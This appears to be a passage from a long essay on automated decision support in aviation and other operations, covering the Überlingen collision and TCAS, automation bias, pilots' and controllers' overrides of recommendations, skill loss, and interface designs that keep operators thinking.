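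However, people too often judge a case to be an exception to a formula. A 1989 review in *Science* by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl found that professionals who could see a formula's answer and change it generally did worse than the formula alone, because they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 companies that used a test to rate job applicants. Managers who made more exceptions to the ratings hired workers who left sooner.

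Suppose a tool chooses between two plans in each of 100 cases and picks the better one in 80. A controller overrules it in 30 cases and is right in 10 of them. She corrects 10 mistakes but makes 20 new ones, so the number of correct choices falls to 70. If she had overruled it in only 8 cases and been right in 6, the number would have risen to 84. To improve on the tool, she has to be right in more than half the cases where she overrules it, which is hard when the tool is wrong in only a fifth of all cases.

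A broken leg is a specific fact that she can name and a colleague can check. A feeling that today's storm is different isn't such a fact, but it is a good reason to make a phone call and look for one.

### The Überlingen collision

In one decision, whether to climb or descend to avoid a collision, aviation rules now require pilots to follow a machine even against an air traffic controller's instruction. The mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002 did much to settle that rule.

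A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed near the town of Überlingen. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. One controller was working alone while his colleague rested, as managers had allowed on quiet nights for years. Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft nearby and advises the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

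| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts to instruct the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS issues a "climb" advisory to the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory to the Boeing; the Tupolev's pilot is already starting down |
| 34 | The Boeing's crew begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
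| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's experienced crew had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute and a half, and the pilot at the controls had said he could see it. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, and the navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

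The controller's instruction might have prevented the collision if the Boeing had not had TCAS. The aircraft collided 1,110 feet below their cruising height, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed more than 1,000 feet above the Tupolev. The Boeing descended because its crew correctly followed their TCAS advisory. Advisories issued to two aircraft protect both if both crews follow them, but can be worse than no advisories if only one crew does.

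The BFU identified the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed the TCAS regulations, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, described a similar conflict elsewhere in its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002). A Boeing 737 was flying towards another aircraft at the same height when a busy controller belatedly told it to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the other aircraft to descend as well.

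### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS needs little information compared with a controller. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain the logic, which in simplified form is:

1. The aircraft sends radio queries to others nearby, up to once a second. Each reply contains the other aircraft's height, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance.
2. TCAS extends both flight paths at their present speeds. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it issues a traffic alert or, when the danger is greater, a resolution advisory that recommends a manoeuvre.
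3. To choose a direction, TCAS calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react. It picks the direction that gives the larger vertical gap when the aircraft are closest.
4. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that still gives the required gap. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory as the situation develops.

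If both aircraft have TCAS, they exchange their chosen directions over a data link. Once one has chosen to climb, the other has to descend or stay below it. If both choose the same direction at the same time, a fixed rule based on their identification codes determines which one changes.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 800 knots. They will meet in 36 seconds, which is as long as the crews at Überlingen had. One pilot reacts after 5 seconds and takes about 3 more to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, so he is about 740 feet lower when the aircraft meet. They pass nearly 1,500 feet apart if the other pilot has climbed in the same way, but are still at the same height if he has also descended.

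The right direction for one crew depends on what the other crew are about to do, and neither crew can see this in time. A pilot with thirty years' experience has no better way of knowing it than a beginner, but the data link settles the question at once.

TCAS consists of hand-written rules, and even a small change to one can alter the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. For its successor, ACAS X, developers gave a computer a model of how encounters develop and set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. The computer then worked out the best advisory for each situation, allowing for uncertainty about where the aircraft are and how the pilots will respond. The version meant to replace TCAS on airliners uses the same set of vertical advisories, so pilots should not need to learn a new kind of manoeuvre.

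### Priority over the controller

Pilots must now follow an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) by BAZL, the Swiss regulator. There are narrow exceptions. After the accident, EUROCONTROL held that an advisory outranks everything except basics such as not hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. American crews may also decline an advisory if they believe it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. The Tupolev crew misjudged where the Boeing would pass, which is a reason to use that last exception sparingly.

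Katz and colleagues report that the risk of a mid-air collision for airliners has fallen almost a hundredfold since 1970, to about one per 650 million flight hours. At today's traffic of about 75 million flight hours a year, that is one collision roughly every nine years. TCAS accounts for only part of this decline, because it came into wide use only in the mid-1990s, and radar, procedures and training improved over the same period.

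Pilots follow the advisories less reliably than the rule implies. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and measured compliance in two ways. Airline pilots received 763 of the advisories and responded as follows:

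| Response | By vertical speed alone | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 41% | 59% |
| Followed weakly | Not measured | 30% |
| Not followed | 25% | 6% |
| Flew the opposite way | 30% | 1% |
| Overreacted | 4% | 4% |

The second method is fairer. A pilot who takes the expected five seconds to react needs about three more to reach the required speed, so an aircraft may still be climbing when the first method checks it. Almost all the "opposite" responses were to advisories to level off, and most of those pilots were probably levelling off. But even by the second method, airline pilots fully followed only about a third of the advisories to climb or descend.

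The vertical distance between aircraft increased when pilots followed TCAS advisories correctly and tended to decrease when they did not follow them. The researchers did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Some may have had the other aircraft in sight. Near busy airports, pilots often keep apart by eye, and TCAS issues many unnecessary advisories. Other pilots may have been too gentle on the controls. Airbus offers a function that either flies the advisory through the autopilot or guides the pilot through it on the instruments. When the autopilot flies the advisory, the recommendation becomes an automatic action that the crew can interrupt.

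TCAS can replace the crew's judgement because avoiding a collision is a decision that suits automated advice unusually well. The crew have only seconds to act, and the choice is mostly between climbing and descending. Other aircraft report their height directly, so the important facts are in the data, and everyone involved wants the same result. The crew can also return to their original height within a minute or two. If any of these features is missing, the advice gets worse. For example, TCAS cannot detect a glider that has no transponder.

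### Diagnosis and driving

Recent results suggest that software can now do well at much less structured tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* described a study published in *Science* that tested an AI system called MAI-DxO. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

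The AI had to decide what to find out, which answers one objection to the older research. Its lead was also larger on the hard cases, where people often expect experience to matter most. For most generalists, an unusual disease fails the Kahneman–Klein conditions because they may never have seen a case, while an AI can draw on many published ones. The same may be true of a rare plant fault if engineers have documented it.

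The study also scored each simulated case against a correct diagnosis, while a disrupted schedule in a control room can have several acceptable answers. A controller who asks when the aircraft will be ready may get a wrong answer from someone who wants to sound hopeful, and she may have to negotiate before anything happens. The study did not test how well an AI handles unreliable answers or negotiation, or whether real patients fared better.

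Driverless taxis provide evidence from real operations. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In November, however, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

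Most drivers would have understood at once what the patrol cars were for. The 82% figure still matters, because anyone who wants fewer injuries should care about the average, and people make dangerous mistakes on ordinary roads every day. But several self-driving cars made a similar mistake, which is a particular risk when one program controls a whole fleet. An airline that used one optimiser for every aircraft could also repeat an error many times before anyone noticed.

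Software that makes fewer errors than people can still do more harm if more of its errors occur in unusual cases, where mistakes are more serious. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, 980 are ordinary and 20 are unusual. Software gets 1% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the unusual ones wrong, for about 18 errors. People get 3% and 15% wrong, for about 32. If an error in an unusual case does ten times as much harm, however, the software's errors do as much harm as about 90 ordinary errors, and the people's as much as about 59. Giving software the ordinary cases and people the unusual ones would reduce the total to about 40, the best result of the three, but this works only if somebody can identify the unusual cases in time. California and Waymo made a rough division of this kind when the cars stayed off freeways but kept running on city streets.

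### A forecast from 2007

The Brazilian study *Airline Disruption Management* quotes a 2007 paper of the same title by Niklas Kohl and four colleagues. They saw "little reason to believe" that airlines could soon automate disruption management as far as they had automated crew and fleet scheduling. In their view, "humans must be involved in the actual decision-making".

Kohl and his colleagues were not hostile to software. A 2004 version of their *Airline Disruption Management* describes a project that had installed, in a major airline's control centre, the first prototype of a tool that handled several resources at once, such as aircraft and crews. Clausen, Larsen and Larsen (2005), in *Disruption Management in the Airline Industry*, saw the same contrast between planning and recovery. They called optimisation a success in planning, but thought that no planning tool had yet coped with the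 complexity of the day of operation.

Airlines now use optimisers to repair aircraft and crew schedules during the day, a large change since 2007. Software has also begun to handle some of the context that controllers used to gather by telephone. AIN describes a forecasting tool at the charter airline FlyExclusive that can flag a late flight and the tight connection after it, and can detect when the passenger is also running late, so the delay does not matter. The head of a charter brokerage told the same conference that three people now do work that would probably have needed eight or ten three years earlier. This is his own estimate, and a broker does not have to coordinate a hundred aircraft and their crews.

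Connecting the tools has taken longer. The consultancy Oliver Wyman's *Airlines need more than new tech to cut disruption impacts* (July 2026) reports that recovery software has historically been split between aircraft, crews, passengers and maintenance, and that airlines are now eager to join the parts. No major airline is publicly known to let software rebuild a disrupted day's schedule without a person's approval.

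The forecast has therefore held in practice for nineteen years, but that is weaker evidence about what software can do. Unconnected systems, poor records, labour agreements and the law have all slowed automation, and none of them shows that a program could not make the decision if it had the facts. Language-model agents have also only just reached airline operations.

FlyExclusive's Matt Liotta took a firmer position at the conference, saying that AI is "never going to be 100%" and that some things in aviation have to be. He is right that nobody should ask a language model to guess a runway number or add up a pilot's hours, and, as he pointed out, it can call an exact tool for such jobs. But many operational decisions have no guaranteed answer, and the pilots in the TCAS study were also far from 100%. For those decisions, AI's imperfect record has to be compared with the imperfect record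 of experienced people.

### Which decisions software can take over

A decision suits software better when there is little time for anything else, the facts are in the data, similar cases recur, staff can undo a mistake and everyone agrees on the goal. Five decisions show how much operational work varies:

| Decision | Time available | Are the facts in the data? | Do similar cases recur? | Can staff undo it? | Is the goal clear? |
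|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend to avoid a collision | Seconds | Yes, if the other aircraft has a working transponder | Often across all airlines | Yes, quickly | Yes |
| Load contingency fuel for an ordinary flight | Minutes or hours | Mostly | Thousands of times a day | Yes, until departure | Mostly |
| Exchange two aircraft on a normal day | Minutes | Mostly | Daily | Usually, until boarding | Mostly |
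| Cancel a large part of the schedule | Hours | Partly | A few times a year | Hardly | No |
| Choose where to land after several failures | Minutes | Partly | Almost never | No | Partly |

In collision avoidance, choosing a direction takes a few measurements and agreement with the other aircraft, and the system's designers have already built in the safety margin. A pilot's judgement about which way to go adds little and can do great harm. The argument against replacement is therefore wrong in this case to assume that good decisions need tacit knowledge, knowledge of the situation, a sense of safety margins and an understanding of the law.

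For fuel and aircraft exchanges, the first premise is partly true. The second, that software lacks some of the necessary knowledge, depends on how much of what staff learn by telephone reaches the airline's systems. A recommendation could reasonably become the default for these decisions, with staff free to change it when they can name a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the software doesn't take into account. Dispatchers and cost analysts disagree about how bad it is to run short of fuel, so the airline would first have to settle that question. It would then have to check whether the changes staff make improve the results.

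When an airline has to cancel many flights, software can quickly compare a thousand ways to cut the schedule, but someone has to decide how to weigh stranded passengers against tomorrow's departures. The information available may also be unreliable, as Southwest's crew records were in 2022. Large cancellations seldom repeat themselves, so neither a model nor a manager can learn much from past ones. Extra time does help people decide in these cases, because they can use it to find out more.

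In the last row, software lacks much of the knowledge, but the crew may lack it too. The argument against replacement assumes that experienced people have this knowledge, but simulator crews chose different airports after the same failures, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. The crew should still decide, since they can feel how the aircraft handles and nobody has shown that software would choose better. Software can take over part of the work by listing the runways within reach, with the wind and landing distance at each, because some of the simulator crews were slow to look these up.

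A decision can move from one row to another during a single shift. An aircraft swap that was routine at noon may use up the last spare before a storm at six, and the request will look the same on the screen. An airline that lets software make swaps on its own therefore needs a rule for when a person must approve them first. The rule might require approval for any swap that uses the last spare aircraft, or whenever the crew records are more than half an hour old.

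## How experienced people follow, reject and depend on recommendations

Requiring a person to approve any swap that uses the last spare aircraft helps only if that person would notice a bad swap. An operations controller might approve a swap that software proposes even though she would have kept the spare if she had planned the evening herself. She may also override (reject or change) a good recommendation. In experiments, experienced pilots and air traffic controllers have made both mistakes. There is also some evidence that people who work with a tool for long enough get worse at working without it.

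### The flight-planning experiments

In the early 1990s, researchers in Ohio built a program to help pilots change an aircraft's route during a flight. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested three versions of it on 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

Ten pilots drew their own routes by clicking on points on a map, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had all these tools, but the computer also put a suggested route on the map as soon as each case began. Everyone could look at the same weather displays. The pilots thought aloud as they worked through the same four flights, with these results:

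| Flight | Choice | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Received a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Took the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Took the faster northern route | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Took the shorter northern route | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

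On the flight to San Antonio, the computer's eastern route ran between two large, severe thunderstorms that could have merged. The program did not account for uncertainty in the forecast, so it treated the gap between them as clear. A western route was better, but four of the ten pilots who were automatically given the eastern route chose to fly it.

Nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out routes in more than one direction, so they had not simply accepted the recommendation. Five of those who drew their own routes did the same, as did three of those who could ask for a recommendation. Several ruled out a western route solely because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes near the end. They then fell back on the eastern route already on the screen, without examining the storms beside it as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

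The flight from Portland helps to explain this. All 30 pilots went north of a storm. Those who drew their own routes had to pick each leg in turn, so they zoomed in on the place where they could turn back towards their destination. They saw that the direct leg passed close to the storm, considered what would happen if the storm moved, and mostly stayed further north. The others tended to look at the computer's finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine. Both choices were reasonable that day, but on the San Antonio flight pilots needed to consider whether the forecast was wrong. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, since the design of the tool had changed what the pilots looked at and thought about.

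The San Antonio result is weak by itself. With ten pilots in each group, chance would produce a gap of four to one or larger about three times in ten. The evidence for a difference on the Portland flight is much stronger. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, also drew on tests with 27 airline dispatchers and concluded that a recommendation shown early can change how people assess the situation as well as which plan they choose.

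The pilots who worked without recommendations made other mistakes. On the flight from Oakland, four of them went south into headwinds, which added about eight minutes and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the group had never looked at the winds. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed, and another arrived at the dangerous eastern route on his own by choosing one leg at a time. Removing the recommendations would have replaced some errors with others. Layton and colleagues saw no apparent link between how well the pilots did and how much they had flown, although all of them had flown a great deal.

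### Brittleness and automation bias

The program's failure over Texas is an example of brittleness, in which a system performs well in the situations it was built for and fails sharply outside them. Smith gives several causes. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and they may simplify the task to save time or money, misjudge how the system will behave, or make mistakes in building it.

A modern planner could compare many possible weather outcomes, which would fix this defect, but its designers will have overlooked something else. Layton and colleagues had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but like their pilots, they did not realise beforehand that uncertainty would matter on the Portland flight.

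Brittleness is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but automation bias can make that person a poor safeguard. It leads people to act on bad advice and to miss problems the machine has not flagged. In an experiment Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots in a simulator received a false engine-fire message while their other instruments looked normal. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

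Experience gives some protection against wrong recommendations. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time. An employer who relies on senior staff would therefore catch more errors, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated most of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

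Warning people about automation bias helps only partly. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that training students about it made them less likely to act on wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the machine hadn't flagged. This bears on the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias. Two people working together also did no better than one, which is relevant to the FAA's SMART, whose recommendations pass through several reviewers. If each reviewer assumes that the others have checked, later approvals may add little. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than traffic managers, so the study justifies testing the reviewers but doesn't prove that they fail.

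### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People can also trust a recommendation too little. A European research project called MUFASA tested this by disguising air traffic controllers' own work as recommendations. Sixteen experienced controllers first used a simulator to resolve conflicts, in which two aircraft were due to pass too close together. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) explains that each controller unknowingly met the same conflict four times, which gave the researchers a record of how he or she usually resolved it.

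In a later session, the controllers received advice that they believed came from a computer. According to Leonardo Times, half of it was their own earlier solution and half was a colleague's different but workable one. They accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly, but TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* records that they rejected 61 of those 256 solutions (23.8%).

The experiment cannot show whether controllers are prejudiced against machines, because it had no comparison in which they believed that a person had given the advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn made that comparison in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, telling five experienced Swedish controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The participants rated the "human" advice as slightly safer, although the solutions were the same, but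 they accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice. The study was designed to explain why controllers reject advice, yet two participants said that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. It was too small to show whether the stated source mattered.

Inconsistency is a more likely explanation for at least some of the rejections. Westin's later analysis showed that controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but not in which way they turned it or by how many degrees. A controller who turned an aircraft by 20 degrees on Monday might prefer 30 on Thursday and reject her earlier answer, even if she had no bias against automation. Some of the "own" solutions were also averages of several attempts, so she might never have chosen exactly what the screen showed.

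These rejections probably did little harm because the controllers could replace one safe solution with another. Rejecting good advice matters more when the replacement is worse, or when working it out takes time needed for another problem.

In newer work, controllers' preferred safety margins seem to explain part of their resistance to recommendations. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested AI advice with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Some advice matched the individual's usual approach, some matched the group's, and some came from a program that ignored their preferences and tried to find the best solution. Controllers responded better to this last kind when the distance it left between aircraft was closer to the distance they preferred. A control centre could settle some disagreements with the software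 in advance by discussing how much distance it should leave.

Each controller had solved 36 conflicts in a three-hour session, which was not enough data to train a reliable model of one person. So the researchers had to construct the personal advice from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.

Even if developers solve this problem, making advice resemble a controller's own work could be a bad idea. Westin warns that such systems can gain people's trust regardless of how well they perform. A controller with a bad habit would receive advice that confirms it.

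Staff also learn to reject advice when too much of it is useless. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors in hospitals and clinics overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were justified, but a doctor who dismisses nine pointless warnings can easily dismiss the tenth as pointless too. Controllers may respond the same way to an optimiser that keeps proposing swaps the ground crew cannot carry out.

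### When overrides are worth having

A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are unsound. Following an unsound recommendation costs 10 units. Rejecting a sound one costs 1, because staff lose time and end up with a slightly worse plan. Assume also that an expert who catches an unsound recommendation replaces it with a good plan at no cost. If she catches c of the unsound recommendations and wrongly rejects r sound ones, then

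total cost = 10 × (50 − c) + r

| Who reviews the recommendations | Unsound ones caught | Sound ones rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| An expert who catches most of the errors | 40 | 95 | 100 + 95 = 195 |
| An expert who catches few of them | 10 | 95 | 400 + 95 = 495 |

The expert who catches 40 saves 305 units, while the one who catches 10 saves only 5, which would not cover her salary. A manager who looked only at the number of overrides would see little difference between them, because the first expert overrides the software 135 times and the second 105 times. Publishing the number of overrides, as critics of SMART would like, would show whether reviewers ever object, but not whether they object to the right things.

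If a share p of an expert's overrides are correct, each override prevents 10p units of harm on average and causes 1 − p. Overriding therefore reduces harm when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be above 1/11, or about 9%. If all mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be a half. The better expert is right in 30% of her overrides and the other in 9.5%, barely above the 9% threshold. When accepting an unsound recommendation is much more dangerous than needlessly rejecting a sound one, a reviewer can be wrong in most of her objections and still reduce harm overall.

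Both rows could describe the same person. She might catch 40 errors if she thought about each problem before seeing the software's answer, but only 10 at the end of a night shift with the answer already on the screen. An employer could measure this by planting known errors in simulator sessions. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray screens to see whether security staff notice them.

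### Loss of skill

People who review recommendations may also get worse at it over the years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they could not automate. These include taking over when the automation fails, which may be the hardest task. Taking over requires practised skills and a current understanding of what the plant is doing, and operators gain little of either by watching a machine.

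*Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, which applies Bainbridge's argument to newer systems, adds that taking over from the automation may take longer than doing the whole job by hand, because the operator first has to work out how the automation was handling the situation.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant bring skills they learned by running it themselves, which their successors will lack. A company could therefore run an automated system successfully for years before anyone noticed the problem. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

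Her argument was mainly about automatic control, which leaves people less to do than recommendations do. But approving plans gives people little practice in making them. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, a controller who accepts an aircraft swap sees how the software's choice turned out, but learns less about what she would have chosen.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

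Before the AI was introduced, the experienced specialists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. If the AI caused this drop, it reduced their detection rate by about a fifth within months.

The study's design cannot establish that using AI caused the change. Nobody assigned doctors or centres at random to start using AI, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier.

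In the same study, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on, below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. In a 2023 analysis of 21 randomised trials, by contrast, AI raised the detection rate from about 36% to 44%. Something besides lost skill may therefore have lowered the rates in the later period. Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have been paying less attention when its marks were missing, which they could correct more quickly than a loss of skill.

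In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues studied which skills fade when pilots rely on automation. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse. These results are worrying for dispatchers and operations controllers, whose work consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking.

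*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Participants saw two simulated encounters between ships, first without and then with advice from an AI assistant. They liked the idea of an extra tool, particularly for building young officers' confidence. But some feared that an officer "would stop thinking by himself" and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic.

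These are opinions, and the researchers did not measure anyone's skill. Most participants also said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. Since its advice was always correct and usually matched their own plans, the survey cannot show whether they would have resisted bad advice. Their concern about junior officers still deserves attention, because an officer who has always had the assistant may never develop the skill, while a captain who loses it might recover it with practice.

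### Do people and AI do better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test the usual hope that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes and so do better together than either alone. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while creating content, such as text, showed more promise.

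When people outperformed the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. The combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations, when the AI was the better performer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no clear difference on average.

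This is a reason to keep an experienced controller in charge of decisions she makes better than the software, and a reason for caution about those she makes worse. An airline that requires human approval for both may lose as much from the decisions she makes worse as it gains from the others. The case for human review therefore weakens as software improves, unless the reviewer has information the software lacks.

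Most of these experiments were short, used AI systems from 2023 or earlier and, like the older comparisons of experts with formulas, gave people and machines much the same information. Newer control-room experiments do not settle the question for experts either. *Managing the unexpected* compared a group of 23 people who received AI advice on handling faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant with three groups who had less support. The participants were mostly chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25.

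In an older analysis that is closer to operations, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014 on what happens as machines take over more of a task. More automation helped when it worked but did harm when it failed. The harm became most likely when the machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action. This is the step from a forecast to a recommendation, so one way to protect people's judgement is to have the machine provide forecasts without recommending actions.

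### Designs that keep people thinking

Air traffic researchers have developed displays that show the feasible space, meaning all the actions that would keep aircraft safely apart, and leave the choice to the controller. One version draws a ring around the selected aircraft and marks in red the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that the control centre in Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, introduced a tool of this type in 2024.

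Zou and colleagues conclude from earlier tests that these displays help controllers but do not necessarily make operations more efficient, and that controllers using them often miss the best solution. The pilots who drew their own routes in the 1990s had the same difficulty.

A feasible-space display can also help people check a recommendation. Clark Borst and colleagues reported in 2017 that 16 participants in a simulation were better at detecting and diagnosing faulty advice in complex traffic when the display showed more clearly which aircraft caused each red area. But the extra information also seemed to encourage them to take over from the automation when nothing was wrong. Trainees in the Swedish study said a fuller display helped them understand the advice, but they accepted no more of it than with a simpler display.

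Showing several options is another way to make people choose. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm, so that a pilot would have to compare them and might notice that one depended on the forecast. They did not test this, and warned that pilots might consider only the routes on the screen. In 2007, Ericka Rovira and colleagues tested something similar in a simulated military task. Software errors did more harm when the software ranked or selected options than when it only organised the information. Showing three good options may therefore be better than showing one, but a list that leaves out the right answer can mislead people just as a single wrong recommendation can.

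With critiquing software, the person makes a plan first, and the computer comments only if it detects a problem. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested such a program in 1999 with technologists who identify antibodies in blood before transfusions. Those who had the critiques made fewer wrong identifications, and did better even on a case that went beyond the program's knowledge. An optimiser could do this in a control centre with little new technology, since it can already check whether a controller's plan breaks a rule and estimate how much more it costs than the cheapest one. The controller would get practice in planning, and the software could catch a crew limit she forgot. But she must make a plan every time, and in a large disruption she may not have time.

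A simpler version has people decide before they see the recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar ways of making people think reduced their acceptance of wrong advice, although people liked the more demanding designs least. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded their own opinion first agreed less often with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first can therefore reduce automation bias but make people hold too firmly to their first opinion. It suits decisions where there is time for it and following bad advice would do much more harm than rejecting good advice. It would be dangerous in collision avoidance, where a pilot who had already decided to descend might not obey an instruction to climb.

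Some airlines' software now collects reasons for overrides. Aerospace America reports that when a dispatcher dismisses a route suggested by Flyways, a program from the company that supplies SMART, the program prompts for a reason, such as the weather or the route passing too close to something. It then uses these answers to improve later suggestions. The reasons let an airline separate "broken legs" from vague unease and see which facts to add to its data. But a program that learns from every rejection also learns from mistaken ones, so before the software adopts the reasons, someone needs to check a sample of them against what happened.

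Accepted recommendations need checking too, but people don't give reasons for accepting them. The formaldehyde study recorded how many plant displays each operator opened and how quickly they reacted. An airline could use similar records to see whether a controller looked at the crew's hours before approving a plan.

None of these designs preserves a skill if people never work without the tool. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice in a simulator. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots' manual flying skill was more closely related to how much they had recently flown by hand than to their total experience. This is a correlation, and pilots who enjoy flying by hand may also be better at it, but it fits what the other studies suggest. An operations controller could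 practise in a similar way by planning the recovery from a recorded disruption once a month with the recommendations switched off, then comparing her plan with the software's. The airline would also learn which decisions she still makes better than the software.
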